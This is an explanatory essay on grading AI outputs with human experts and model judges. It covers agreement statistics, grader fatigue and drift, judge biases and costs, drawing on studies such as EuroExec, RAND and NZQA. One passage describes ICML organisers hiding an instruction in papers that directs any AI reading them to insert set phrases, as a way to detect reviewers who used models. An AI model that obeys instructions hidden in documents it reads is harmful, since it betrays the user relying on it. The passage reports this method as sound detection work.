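| 600 answers, twice each | 1,200 | $30,000 | ±3.6 points |
| 1,200 answers, once each | 1,200 | $30,000 | ±2.8 points |

Grading all 600 answers a second time doubles the cost and barely narrows the margin of error. Riley and colleagues likewise found in simulations that grading a set of documents once gave more stable rankings than grading half as many twice. They caution that they used expert graders, studied translation, and looked only at rankings.

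The formula understates the margin because it treats every grading error as independent. An expert who is strict on one answer is usually strict on the next. If five experts share the work and their personal pass rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, the margin for 600 answers grows from about ±4 to about ±6 points. Grading more answers can't bring it below ±4.4 unless the company also hires more experts. With 20 experts, the margin for 600 answers would be about ±4.5.

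In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated comparisons between a model and a deliberately worsened copy. They used toxicity ratings in which the same people had rated whole batches of comments. Detecting the difference in accuracy took 500 ratings when the simulation ignored this overlap in raters, and 2,500 when it took the overlap into account.

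One grade per answer is also too few when the aim is to measure how much opinions vary. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, ran simulations based on seven sets of subjective ratings, such as how offensive a tweet is. They treat the range of people's responses as the truth that a model should match, and a single rating can't show that range. For many measures, even 5 to 10 ratings per item were too few, and the best use of a fixed budget was sometimes to collect 100 ratings on each of a small number of items. The number of ratings needed also depends on the measure. For accuracy against the most common label, Pandita and colleagues found that one rating per comment was enough in the toxicity data, while 350 chatbot conversations rated for safety needed 40 ratings each.

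Verdicts on single answers need at least two grades each, because with only one, nobody can tell which verdicts are doubtful. If the experts' errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, a 15% disagreement rate means each expert misgrades about 8% of answers. One grade each would leave about 49 of the 600 answers with the wrong verdict, while two grades each, with a third expert to settle disagreements, would leave about 11. The second approach takes around 1,290 grades and costs $32,250. That is worth paying if a wrong pass could harm a client, but not if the company only wants the average.

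### The budget, adjudication and the report

The hypothetical company mainly wants to know the pass rate, so it pays for one grade per answer and spends a little more to find out how reliable the grades are.

| Step | Grades | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grade all 600 answers once | 600 | $15,000 |
| Have a second expert regrade 120 of them | 120 | $3,000 |
| Have a third expert settle 18 disagreements | 18 | $450 |
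| Total | 738 | $18,450 |

The pilot and the training cost extra. The company picks the 120 answers at random and mixes them into the second experts' ordinary work, with the first grades hidden. It should calculate agreement before adjudication, because afterwards every answer has a single agreed grade. Here the experts agree on 102 of 120 answers, or 85%, and kappa is about 0.69 if the first and second experts each pass 60% of the answers. With so few answers, the 85% has a margin of error of about 6 points either way.

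The third expert should grade each disputed answer before reading the other two experts' reasons. The experts could instead discuss the answer, which sometimes brings out a fact that one of them missed, but the most confident speaker can win regardless of who is right.

Besides correcting 18 verdicts, the adjudicated grades can reveal a bias in the first grades. If the third expert changes 12 of the first grades from pass to fail and none from fail to pass, the first grades overstated the pass rate on those 120 answers by 10 points. They probably overstate it on the other 480 answers too. Adjudication doesn't catch mistakes that both experts made.

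When agreement is low, the pattern of disagreements usually shows why. If they cluster on one line of the rubric, that line needs rewriting. If one expert is involved in most of them, the company needs to train her further or replace her. If they are scattered, the task may be more subjective than the company thought, or the graders may lack the expertise for it.

Readers of the results need the rubric, the number of graders and their qualifications, the number of answers also graded by a second person, raw agreement and kappa, and the pass rate with its margin of error. If a company can afford to grade only 150 answers and 60% pass, the margin is plus or minus 8 points, so the company can't tell whether the model meets a 65% target.

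### EuroExec as a full campaign

Sovrano AI, the company behind EuroExec, published the study in August 2026. Its experts wrote 413 questions from cases they had worked on. For each question, the expert who wrote it also made a checklist of 5 to 10 things a good answer should contain. Six models answered every question, and two experts in the field graded each answer. An expert took about five hours to read and grade the six answers to one question, so the grading took more than 4,000 hours in total.

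Arnal and colleagues count a question as solved when the answer averages at least 3 out of 5 on the rubric and meets at least 60% of the checklist. The table also includes scores from an automated judge, DeepSeek v4-Pro, which graded the full set with the same criteria.

| Model | Solved | Rubric, people | Rubric, judge | Checklist, people | Checklist, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 56.9% | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
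| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.1% | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

The ranking of the models is reliable, even though two graders often disagreed about the same answer. Arnal and colleagues estimate that 100 questions would typically have been enough to separate each model from the next. About 1,000 hours of grading might have been enough to produce a ranking alone.

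The gap between people and models is less certain. On 33 questions, the person who wrote the question also wrote an answer, which other experts graded without knowing its source. The question writers solved 92.4% of the questions, compared with 39.4% for Fable 5. But they had written the checklists too, so they knew what the graders would look for. They had also revised their questions and checklists, about 30 times on average, until a weaker model's answers met no more than 60% of the checklist. Both steps favour the human answers, so although the experts probably did write better answers than the models, the size of their lead partly reflects the design.

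The judge put the six models in the same order as the people but exaggerated the differences. On the checklist, it put Fable 5 ahead of Mistral Large by 34 points, where the people had found a gap of 24. It also agreed with individual graders better than they agreed with each other, with a Kendall's tau of 0.47 against 0.34 for the direct rankings. Arnal and colleagues dismiss this as a product of the judge's exaggerated scores, but that explanation is incomplete because tau depends only on order, which stretching a scale doesn't change. A judge with less random error than a single human grader would produce the same result. The researchers tested only one judge, as they acknowledge, and their data support the modest conclusion that it could have picked the best model but not measured how good it was.

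They also admit that they can't easily add new models. The original experts become unavailable, and new graders would bring their own standards, so a fair comparison would mean repeating the study. An evaluator who expects to test more systems later can reduce this problem by keeping some old answers and mixing them with the new ones. If the new graders score the old answers lower than the first group did, they are probably stricter.

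### Graders who secretly use a language model

An expert who is tired of reading can paste an answer into a chatbot and copy its verdict. The company then pays $25 for a grade that would have cost it a few cents. Copied grades also corrupt any later test of an automated judge. If a candidate judge agrees with honest graders on 80% of answers, but one grade in five was copied from that same model, measured agreement rises to 84%.

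Counts of this behaviour among expert graders are scarce. The closest come from peer review, where experts also read long documents and judge them. ICML, a machine learning conference, let its 2026 reviewers say whether they wanted to work under a rule against using language models, and applied the rule only to those who had chosen or accepted it. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers caught reviewers who broke the rule. The organisers hid an instruction in each paper that told any model reading the file to include two specific phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by accident.

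They found 795 violations by 506 reviewers, and rejected 497 papers that 398 of these reviewers had submitted to the conference. The violations were about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes reviews by people who were allowed some use of a model, so the rate was higher among those who had promised to use none. The true number of violations is also higher than 795, because the trick was public knowledge for most of the review period and mainly catches people who upload the whole file and paste the output unedited.

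The practice is older and probably more common among crowdworkers. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, estimated that about 30% used a model when summarising text. Asking them not to and making it harder, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, nine of whom said they had used AI to fill in the survey. Of the 100 who had collected written responses from crowdworkers, 44 had seen signs of model use. That 44% doesn't measure how many workers used a model, and researchers who had seen the problem were more likely to answer.

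Some paid graders of AI outputs also use AI to do their tasks. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported in September that several OpenAI contractors had lost their work for this reason. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* relays an anonymous worker's claim that colleagues use AI "all the time". That is one person's impression, but Mercor, a firm that supplies such graders, confirms that it removes people for using AI. Mercor also makes contractors install time-tracking software, according to Futurism.

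Experts who use AI to do their grading are hardest to catch when the grade is a bare pass or fail, because most of the signs researchers look for, such as generic phrasing or stray formatting, appear only in written responses. A company can ask each expert to write a sentence explaining where the answer goes wrong. It can also plant a few answers with errors that specialists catch and leading models miss. An expert who marks several of these as correct either lacks the expertise or isn't reading the answers. Another sign is spending two minutes on an answer that takes 15 to grade properly, though a cheater can wait before submitting.

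AI-writing detectors are a poor basis for accusing anyone, and the guidelines for people who audit OpenAI's contractors forbid using them because they are unreliable. Preventing AI use is more promising than trying to detect it. One researcher in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey preferred a small in-house group with random checks, and others recommended short, meaningful tasks with fair pay. For 600 difficult answers, it may be worth paying for experts to travel and grade in one room under supervision for a few days.

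The company will usually still suspect that some experts used a model. If an expert admits it, the company can regrade the answers that expert graded. If not, it can calculate the pass rate with and without that expert's grades and publish both figures.

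## Fatigue, drift and consistency in human graders and model judges

Even an expert who reads every answer herself may not hold the last one to the same standard as the first. At 15 minutes each, the 600 invented answers take 150 hours to read, and her attention and strictness can change over that time. A model judge doesn't tire and will usually give the same answer the same grade twice, but that grade may be wrong.

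### Why a person's grades change

A tired grader reads less closely, which can raise or lower her grades depending on the task. If failing an answer means finding the error and writing a sentence about it, she will tend to pass more answers, because passing is less work. If she takes off marks wherever a point seems unclear, she may take off more, because more points will seem unclear to her.

A grader's strictness can also drift without fatigue. After seeing the same omission in forty answers, one expert may start to penalize it more harshly, while another may stop seeing it as a fault.

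The previous answer can also affect a grade. A competent answer looks weak after an excellent one, which psychologists call a contrast effect. *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, by Pei, Wang and Li, also describes "generosity erosion", which an earlier study found in hiring, where candidates were less likely to pass if they came just after someone the evaluators had rated generously. If the order is random, contrast helps an answer about as often as it hurts, so it changes the pass rate little, but it can still change the verdict on a particular answer.

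Finally, graders who see mostly good answers come to expect them. People who search luggage X-rays for weapons miss a larger share of them when weapons are rare, and experts looking for rare errors in long answers probably have the same problem, though its size is uncertain. Suppose that 540 of the 600 answers deserve a pass, and the experts miss half of the 60 bad ones. They report a pass rate of 95% instead of 90%. They have also graded 95% of the answers correctly, so the problem is easy to overlook unless someone checks the bad answers separately.

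### What studies of graders have found

The most direct evidence on fatigue comes from a speaking test. *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) compared 72 raters on four schedules that differed in the length of the working day and of each unbroken session. The raters scored about 14,000 recorded answers from the TOEFL iBT, an English test. The researchers already had a "true" score for 5,446 of these, so they could measure accuracy as well as agreement. Accuracy was high overall, but raters with shorter days or shorter sessions were on average more productive, accurate and consistent. The most accurate and consistent group worked six hours a day in three two-hour sessions.

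A TOEFL answer lasts about a minute, so those raters made many more decisions in two hours than an expert who reads eight long answers. The study is a good reason to schedule breaks, but two hours may not be the right limit for every kind of grading.

Pei and colleagues studied the effects of grading order, using 30 million grading records from one large university that uses Canvas, software that by default shows teachers their students' work in order of surname. When teachers followed that order, students whose surnames began with A were graded eighth on average, and those whose surnames began with Z were graded fortieth. Work that teachers graded later got lower marks and ruder comments, and the students who submitted it complained more often.

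Students with late surnames got lower marks when teachers graded in alphabetical order, and the pattern reversed when some teachers graded from Z to A. This is strong evidence that the lower marks came from the grading order rather than from some other difference between the students. The gap between early and late surnames was small, at 0.6 points out of 100 according to FOX 7 Austin's *Study finds lower grades given to students*. It was largest in the social sciences and humanities, where grading leaves more room for interpretation, according to ScienceAlert's *Your initials could seriously impact the grade you receive for an assignment*.

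Pei and colleagues take the extra complaints as a sign that grading gets worse, and not just stricter, as teachers keep grading. This is less convincing, since students have more reason to complain about a low mark whether or not it is fair. An evaluator also can't assume that graders will become stricter. In a crowdsourcing experiment that Pei and colleagues cite, the effect of position differed from item to item.

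Agreement between graders can fall much further than these average marks did. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language. After a short training round, the students worked through seven batches in about ten weeks. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, measured by a version of kappa for several graders that assumes every label is equally likely by chance. Kappa for the whole set was 0.76, which a common scale rates as "excellent", so reporting only that figure would have hidden the decline.

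As the work went on, two of the three students also gave the same label several times in a row more often, which Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret as labelling on autopilot. Speed was not a reliable sign of quality, since the students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady, and agreement dropped most sharply after their pace had levelled off.

Timing was the best predictor of agreement. When all three students labelled a tweet within the same minute, kappa was 0.98, and when their labels were more than a day apart, it was 0.65. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that coursework led the students to spread out the later batches. But students who labelled a tweet within the same minute may have been sitting together and talking, so their labels may not be independent. The short gaps were also most common in the early batches, when the training was fresh.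 The evidence that agreement declined is therefore stronger than the evidence for why it did.

Researchers sometimes time the people who grade AI outputs to check for fatigue. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes an annotator who compared pairs of texts much faster than careful reading might seem to allow. The researchers kept this person's verdicts because the annotator read professionally and worked at a steady pace, and because excluding the verdicts changed the overall win rates by only 0.2 to 1.9 points.

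These reasons are weak. Someone can skim at a steady pace from the first pair to the last. And if five annotators prefer one system 60% of the time while a sixth chooses at random, leaving out the sixth raises the win rate by only 1.7 points, from 58.3% to 60%. Showing the fast annotator some pairs twice would have been a better test.

### Countermeasures

Breaks are the remedy with the best direct evidence. On Ling and colleagues' best schedule, an expert would read eight of the invented answers in a session and 24 in a day. The fee stays the same, and the only drawback is that the work takes more days.

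Grading in random order stops drift from favouring one system, though it doesn't reduce the drift itself. Suppose an expert's pass rate falls by 5 points halfway through her work. If she grades all of one model's answers and then all of another's, the second model looks 5 points worse. In random order, each model loses about 2.5 points, so both pass rates are too low but the comparison is fair. Pei and colleagues recommend random order so that the same person isn't always graded last.

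When one expert grades both models' answers to a question, as advised earlier, reading them back to back makes the weaker answer look worse by contrast and exaggerates the gap. An evaluator who wants an accurate pass rate for each model should have the expert read other answers in between.

Seeded answers, which an evaluator plants knowing the correct grade, can reveal drift as well as cheating, but they do not prevent drift. They might also help graders catch rare errors, since planting bad answers gives graders more to find, but none of the studies above tested this.

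When nobody can be sure of the correct grade, an evaluator can instead have experts regrade some of their earlier answers. Suppose each of five experts regrades ten answers from the first day on the last day, at a total cost of $1,250. Nine of the 50 grades change, eight from fail to pass and one from pass to fail. If the experts were merely inconsistent, changes in either direction would be about equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 4% of the time, so the experts have probably become more lenient. Regrading can't show whether the early or late grades were right, and an expert who remembers an answer may just repeat her old grade.

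### Reading drift from seeded answers

Suppose five experts share the 600 invented answers and each grades 20 a day for six days. The company adds four seeded answers to each expert's daily work, two that deserve a pass and two that deserve a fail. Each expert sees all 24 seeds once, in a different order, because with a single order the later seeds might be harder. Over the six days, the experts grade the seeds as follows.

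| Seeded answers | Days 1–3 | Days 4–6 |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers passed | 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Bad answers passed | 3 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

The experts still pass 90% of good answers, but they now wrongly pass 30% of bad ones, up from 10%. If 60% of the real answers deserve a pass, the reported pass rate rises from 58% (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10%) to 66% (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30%), although the answers are no better.

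Experts who have become stricter pass fewer answers, both good and bad. Experts who have stopped reading and started guessing pass fewer good answers but more bad ones, and these changes can cancel out in the daily pass rate.

With only 30 bad seeds in each half, the 20-point rise has a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could just about explain it. The company should read the nine bad answers that passed before deciding whether to discard three days of work. If most of them come from one expert or involve the same kind of error, it will know which grades to check. If not, it can have someone regrade a random sample of the passes from days 4 to 6. Each expert sees only six bad seeds in each half, which is too few to reveal much about any one expert.

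The 120 seeded grades cost $3,000, and having three outside experts agree on the correct grade for 24 answers costs another $1,800. Answers that three experts agree on are easier than average, so the graders' error rate is probably lower on the seeds than on the real answers, but a change in that rate is still a warning.

### Repeatability in model judges

A judge that grades each answer in a new chat has no memory of the others, so neither fatigue nor contrast can affect it. This advantage disappears if the evaluator grades everything in one long chat. Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 first-year bioscience essays with the teachers' rubric. The average mark was about 6 points higher for GPT-4o and 11 for GPT-5.1 Instant when all the essays were in the same chat than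 when the model had only the rubric and the essay being marked. Kay and colleagues did not check whether marks rose steadily through the chat, so the cause is unclear, but using a new chat for each answer avoids the problem.

Judges set up this way usually give the same grade when they mark the same work again, and few people could do as well on a scale from 0 to 100. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a study by researchers at several British universities, had three models re-mark 100 psychology essays over five days. Gemini 3 Flash gave identical marks in 99% of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 in 98% and GPT-5.4 in 84%.

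Repeating a grade measures only random error. It doesn't reveal a consistent bias, such as always overrating long answers. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) tested two small open models that run on an ordinary company's own machines. Each scored 300 answers three times, and nine people scored the same answers from 0 to 100.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
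| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the human average | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average score minus human average | +23.0 points | +9.5 points |

The more consistent judge was less accurate, so an evaluator who ran each judge several times and chose the one whose results varied less would have picked the wrong one.

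These results are weak evidence about how accurate a strong judge would be. Both judges are small, old models, and the answers came from GPT-2, which is far weaker still, with a median length of only 77 characters. The nine people also agreed almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.967, compared with 0.29 to 0.52 for the experts in EuroExec. Perhaps GPT-2's answers were so poor that there was little to disagree about. Two judges are still enough to support Tiwari's general point that a judge can be consistent and wrong.

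A judge's standard can also change when its provider replaces the model. OpRaise warns that its results hold only for the versions it tested. An evaluator can check for such a change by having the judge regrade the same seeded answers after every update, which costs very little.

### Answer order and juries of judges

A judge that compares two answers may favour the one shown first or the one shown second. Evaluators measure this by showing the judge the same pair in both orders and counting how often the verdict flips. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports this test for eight judges on 419 pairs from LLMBar, a test set of pairs that are deliberately hard to judge. The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, reversed 32% of its verdicts. MiniMax-M2.7, a much stronger model, still reversed 14.7%.

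The figures would probably be lower on easier pairs. The more accurate of the eight judges flipped less, so stronger models may also do better. But running every comparison in both orders only doubles a small cost, and it identifies the pairs where the judge's verdict depends on the order. An evaluator can count those as ties or send them to people. Randomising the order alone is a weaker remedy, because it prevents a consistent bias towards one system but doesn't correct the wrong verdicts.

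Another popular remedy is a jury: several judges vote and the majority decides. If each of three judges is right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. But a pair that misleads a judge once will probably mislead it again. Yang, Hou and Yang represent this by giving each pair its own probability q that a judge gets it right. Across pairs, q averages p, the judge's accuracy, and its spread depends on ρ, the correlation between the judges' errors. If ρ is 0, every pair is equally difficult. If ρ is 1, the judges all get the same pairs right and the same pairs wrong. For three judges, the chance of a correct majority is:

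P = 3 × (average of q²) − 2 × (average of q³)

The model gives q a beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1. With p at 0.75 and ρ at 0.7, the formula gives 75.5%, so two extra judges add half a percentage point. A ρ of 0.7 is realistic, since repeated votes by the same judge on LLMBar had a ρ of 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen. Five votes by the smallest Qwen judge raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. The model's predictions were typically within a percentage point of the jury's actual accuracy, compared with 8 or 9 points for predictions that assumed independent votes.

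Juries of different models also did worse than independent judges would have. Tiwari's two judges correlated at 0.53 with each other, more strongly than either did with people. OpRaise's three models also agreed with each other more than with the human markers. Agreement among model judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right, and a jury is a poor substitute for checking a judge against human grades.

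### Marks pulled towards the middle

OpRaise collected 761 psychology essays by 125 students at three universities and compared three models' marks with the official ones. It tried 27 prompts on each model, chose the one that did best on a fifth of the essays, and combined the models' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models. The table compares the combined marks with the human ones. The degree bands are the classes British universities award, such as a First for marks of 70 and above.

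| University | Essays | Same degree band | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 marks |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 marks |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 marks |

So performance at one university was a poor guide to performance at another, even in the same subject. Every model also avoided extreme marks. On average, the models gave several points less to an essay that people had marked 75, and several points more to one they had marked 50. The spread of the models' marks was 47% to 82% of the human spread, depending on the model and university. Some of the prompts warned the models about this tendency, but it remained even with the best prompts, and combining models couldn't remove an error they all shared.

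Kay and colleagues found a stronger pull toward the middle. Their model predicts that, on average, ChatGPT would give about 66 to an essay that a person marked 50, and about 67 to one that a person marked 80. Both essays would therefore pass if the pass mark were 60 and fail if it were 70.

ChatGPT's overall marks for individual essays ranged from 24 points below the human mark to 21 points above it. Times Higher Education reported a 40-mark gap for one essay, but only on a single criterion, organisation.

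Part of this pull may come from the human marks. Only one person marked each bioscience essay, and a mark of 80 from one person probably reflects some luck. Suppose that two human markers would correlate at 0.6 and that both give an average of 66, as the teachers did. A second person would then give an essay marked 80 about 74 on average, and an essay marked 50 about 56. Even a good second marker would therefore seem to pull marks towards the middle by about 6 points at each end. That is less than half the pull Kay and colleagues found, so human error probably explains some of the effect but not most of it. They acknowledge the problem and suggest comparing models with a consensus of several markers.

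The same pull toward the middle of the scale appears in a medical task. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, had models score 597 clock drawings, from a screening test for cognitive impairment, on a scale of 0 to 5. GPT-5 was within one point of the human score 92% of the time, but the models tended to score the worst drawings 1 instead of 0 and the best 4 instead of 5. Errors at the ends of a scale can only go inwards, but that doesn't fully explain the pattern, because image models trained on the task reproduced the human distribution much more closely.

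The evidence is mixed on whether giving a judge graded examples fixes this. Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-5 a set of 30 example drawings that covered every score, but the pull remained. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a better result with SummEval's summaries. People had given 88% of them the top mark for fluency, while Gemini-Flash gave it to 1%. After four graded examples, the model gave it to 68%. However, a more similar distribution doesn't mean that the right summaries got the top mark, and SummEval's definition of fluency is questionable.

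Not all judges avoid extreme marks. In the same comparison, Mistral-v3 gave 95% of summaries the top mark for relevance, while people gave it to 22%. In EuroExec, the judge exaggerated the differences between models. An evaluator should therefore plot a judge's scores against human scores before trying to correct the judge's scores. Stretching compressed scores restores their spread, but it can't separate good essays from excellent ones if the original scores don't distinguish them.

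### No More Marking's trial

A British trial offers the strongest case for using a model judge instead of tired or careless human graders. No More Marking, a company that runs school writing assessments, had teachers and an AI system compare pairs of essays by 5,251 pupils aged 11 and 12. The AI made each decision twice to counter any preference for one position in the pair. Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could 'revolutionise' assessment* reports that the AI agreed with 81% of 3,640 human decisions. In the company's previous assessment of the same year group, teachers agreed with each other 87% of the time.

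The disagreements were most common where the two essays were close in quality. The company reviewed a sample of the largest disagreements and found that some teachers had clicked the wrong button. Others had let the handwriting influence them and accepted on review that the AI was probably right. An AI system never clicks the wrong button out of tiredness, and these slips are a drawback of human grading.

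But No More Marking sells this method, and its review could only make the AI look better. It examined the disagreements, where a human error counts in the AI's favour, and left out the 81% of cases where the human and the AI agreed but might both have been wrong. Teachers who know the AI's decision may also defer to it too readily, which psychologists call automation bias.

The two agreement rates also suggest that the AI makes about twice as many errors as a teacher. If teachers agree with each other 87% of the time and make independent errors, each is right about 93% of the time. To agree with such a teacher 81% of the time, the AI has to be right about 86% of the time. This comparison assumes that the pairs were equally difficult in both assessments, which nobody has shown. If the AI and the teachers tend to make the same mistakes, the AI is even less accurate.

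The company also found a correlation of 0.65 between pupils' scores in this trial and their scores from the previous September, compared with 0.58 between two earlier assessments that only people had judged. This is some evidence that the AI measures the same ability as the teachers, perhaps with less noise, though the time between tests may have differed between the two comparisons. No More Marking recommends that people still make 10% of the decisions, partly to keep checking the AI. At one school with 269 pupils in the year group, a head of department made that share of the decisions in an hour and 12 minutes.

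## What each way of grading costs

Human grading costs about the same per answer, however many there are. An automated judge costs thousands of dollars before it grades anything and very little per answer after that. Which is cheaper depends mainly on how many answers need grading before the task changes.

### Where the money goes

Reading time is the largest cost of human-only grading. In the invented example, the first grades take $15,000 of the $18,450 budget, and the full budget comes to $30.75 an answer. Recruiting and preparation are extra. Having three experts grade two pilot batches of 30 answers each would cost $4,500, and training five experts on 40 answers each would cost another $5,000.

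Expert grading also takes time. At 24 answers a day, five experts need just over six working days. That delay hardly matters for a team that releases one model a year, but it is too long for experts to grade every version of a system that changes daily.

The first cost of using a judge is the reference labels needed to test it. Suppose a company spends $7,500 to have three experts each grade the same 100 answers, and another $4,000 to write the prompt, connect the judge to its data and analyse the test. After that, it pays for model calls, at perhaps 10 cents an answer, and for experts to check some of the judge's grades.

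| | Human-only | With a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reference labels | none | $7,500 |
| Set-up | none | $4,000 |
| First grade, per answer | $25.00 | $0.10 |
| Regrading and adjudication, per answer | $5.75 | none |
| Experts check 20% of grades, per answer | none | $5.00 |
| Total | $30.75 per answer | $11,500 plus $5.10 per answer |

The table omits the pilot and the training because the company needs both with or without a judge. The judge uses the same rubric, and the experts who write the labels need the same training. Nearly all of the judge's $5.10 pays for people, so switching to a cheaper model would save almost nothing.

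Automated judges also take work to build and maintain. hamel.dev's *Should I build automated evaluators for every failure mode I find?* (2025), a practitioner's guide, lists 100 or more labelled examples, weekly maintenance, and coordination among developers, product managers and experts. It recommends building a judge only for problems that a team will work on repeatedly.

### RAND's comparison with non-experts

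RAND, an American research organisation, has published a detailed comparison of what judges and people cost. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested judges on four sets of work that people had already scored:

- PERSUADE: 235 argumentative essays by school students, scored from 1 to 6.
- BioTAQ: 48 answers by a small open model to specialist biology questions, each with its own checklist of 1 to 22 items.
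- TwistDNA: 70 transcripts of AI agents trying to order a DNA sequence from a supplier, scored from 0 to 6.
- HarmBench: 596 responses to harmful requests, scored from 0 to 3 by adding up three people's verdicts on whether the model had complied.

The judges were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the "mini" versions of both, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all well behind today's best models. The simplest of the five methods, which Dev and colleagues call the single rubric, puts the rubric and the answer into one prompt and asks for a score. In metaprompting, a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail. The list-of-items method makes a separate call for each item on a checklist and adds up the results. Criteria decomposition splits a general rubric into weighted subcriteria. DSPy, a tool for optimising prompts, searches for the wording that gives the lowest error on artificial examples.

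Dev and colleagues measured accuracy by normalised mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the judge's score and the reference score, divided by the length of the scale. On HarmBench's scale of 0 to 3, a judge that is off by 0.3 points on average has an error of 10%. Because the measure leaves out the direction of each miss, it can't show whether a judge is too generous or too strict.

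The table gives the error for GPT-4.1 and, where RAND tested them, for people without expertise in the subject.

| | PERSUADE | BioTAQ | TwistDNA | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 13.4% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 9.8% |
| Metaprompting | 13.1% | 12.9% | 13.3% | 43.6% |
| List of items | – | 14.4% | 8.6% | – |
| Criteria decomposition | 13.6% | – | – | 23.5% |
| DSPy | 20.2% | 12.2% | 18.8% | 46.9% |
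| Non-expert people | 15.9% | 18.7% | – | – |

The single rubric was the best method or close to it on every task, but it did less well with some weaker models. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on BioTAQ fell from 26.3% to 15.5% when the model checked one item at a time.

Some of the elaborate methods may have failed because of fixable engineering problems. Four of the five models had the same error, 18.8%, with DSPy on TwistDNA, which suggests that the optimised prompts led them to give nearly every transcript the same score. Still, an evaluator can reasonably start by pasting the experts' rubric into a prompt and spend the money on labels rather than on elaborate methods.

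Three administrative assistants each graded 47 essays, and three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology each graded all 48 BioTAQ answers. Grading the essays took an assistant five hours and cost $300 at $60 an hour, while GPT-4.1 graded them in ten seconds for 19 cents. Grading the biology answers took an assistant four hours and cost $240, while GPT-4.1 graded them in 16 seconds for 16 cents. In both cases, the judge cost less than a thousandth as much as an assistant. At the rate the crowdworking platform Prolific recommends, about $16 an hour with fees, an assistant would still have cost about 400 times as much as the judge.

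The evidence that the judge was also as accurate is weaker. On the essays, its error was 3 percentage points lower than the assistants', a statistically significant difference. On the biology answers, its error was 5.3 points lower, but the gap shrank to 1.5 points and was no longer statistically significant once Dev and colleagues controlled for differences between graders. The controlled comparison uses a human error of 13.7%, well below the research assistants' average of 18.7%, so it seems to compare the judge with just one of them. If so, that assistant was nearly as accurate as the judge. With three people per task, the result depends heavily on whom RAND happened to recruit, and Dev and colleagues call this part of the study a small, preliminary pilot. They also neither encouraged nor discouraged the use of AI tools, so some of the human graders' scores may have come from a chatbot.

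None of this shows that a judge can replace experts. The study used the experts' scores as the standard for measuring everyone else's error, so it couldn't have found a judge better than the experts even if one existed. The invented company pays $25 a grade because cheaper readers would miss the mistakes that matter, so a judge's ability to match those readers is irrelevant to it.

RAND also assumes that the expert labels already exist, so its prices leave out their cost. The invented company spends $7,500 on labels, which would pay for nearly two million of RAND's model calls at 0.4 cents an answer. Including labels, set-up and checks, grading 600 answers with a judge that passes its test costs the company $14,560, 21% less than human-only grading.

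### Fewer markers in New Zealand

New Zealand's exam authority, NZQA, has used an automated judge nationally and has released internal documents about what it expected to save. Since May 2025, a scoring model trained on earlier human marks has marked a writing test that students typically take in Year 10. The model grades students' writing rather than AI output, but the kinds of costs are the same.

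The Otago Daily Times reports that, according to a paper for the secondary teachers' union, the number of human check markers fell from 100 in 2024 to 34 in 2026. NZQA documents list 43 markers for the writing test in May 2025, which is consistent with a large fall but doesn't confirm either of the union's figures. The scoring model can't be the only cause of the fall, because the union's figures cover reading, writing and maths together, and NZQA redesigned the maths test in 2025 so that most questions, such as multiple-choice ones, no longer need a human marker. People still marked the writing test in full in 2024, so the 100 may have included ordinary markers as well as checkers.

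The remaining human markers still re-marked about 20,000 of more than 55,000 scripts (36%) in May 2025, concentrating on those near the pass mark. NZQA's *Marking for Literacy, Numeracy, Te Reo Matatini me te Pāngarau* puts the usual share at about 40%. The human mark replaces the model's wherever they differ.

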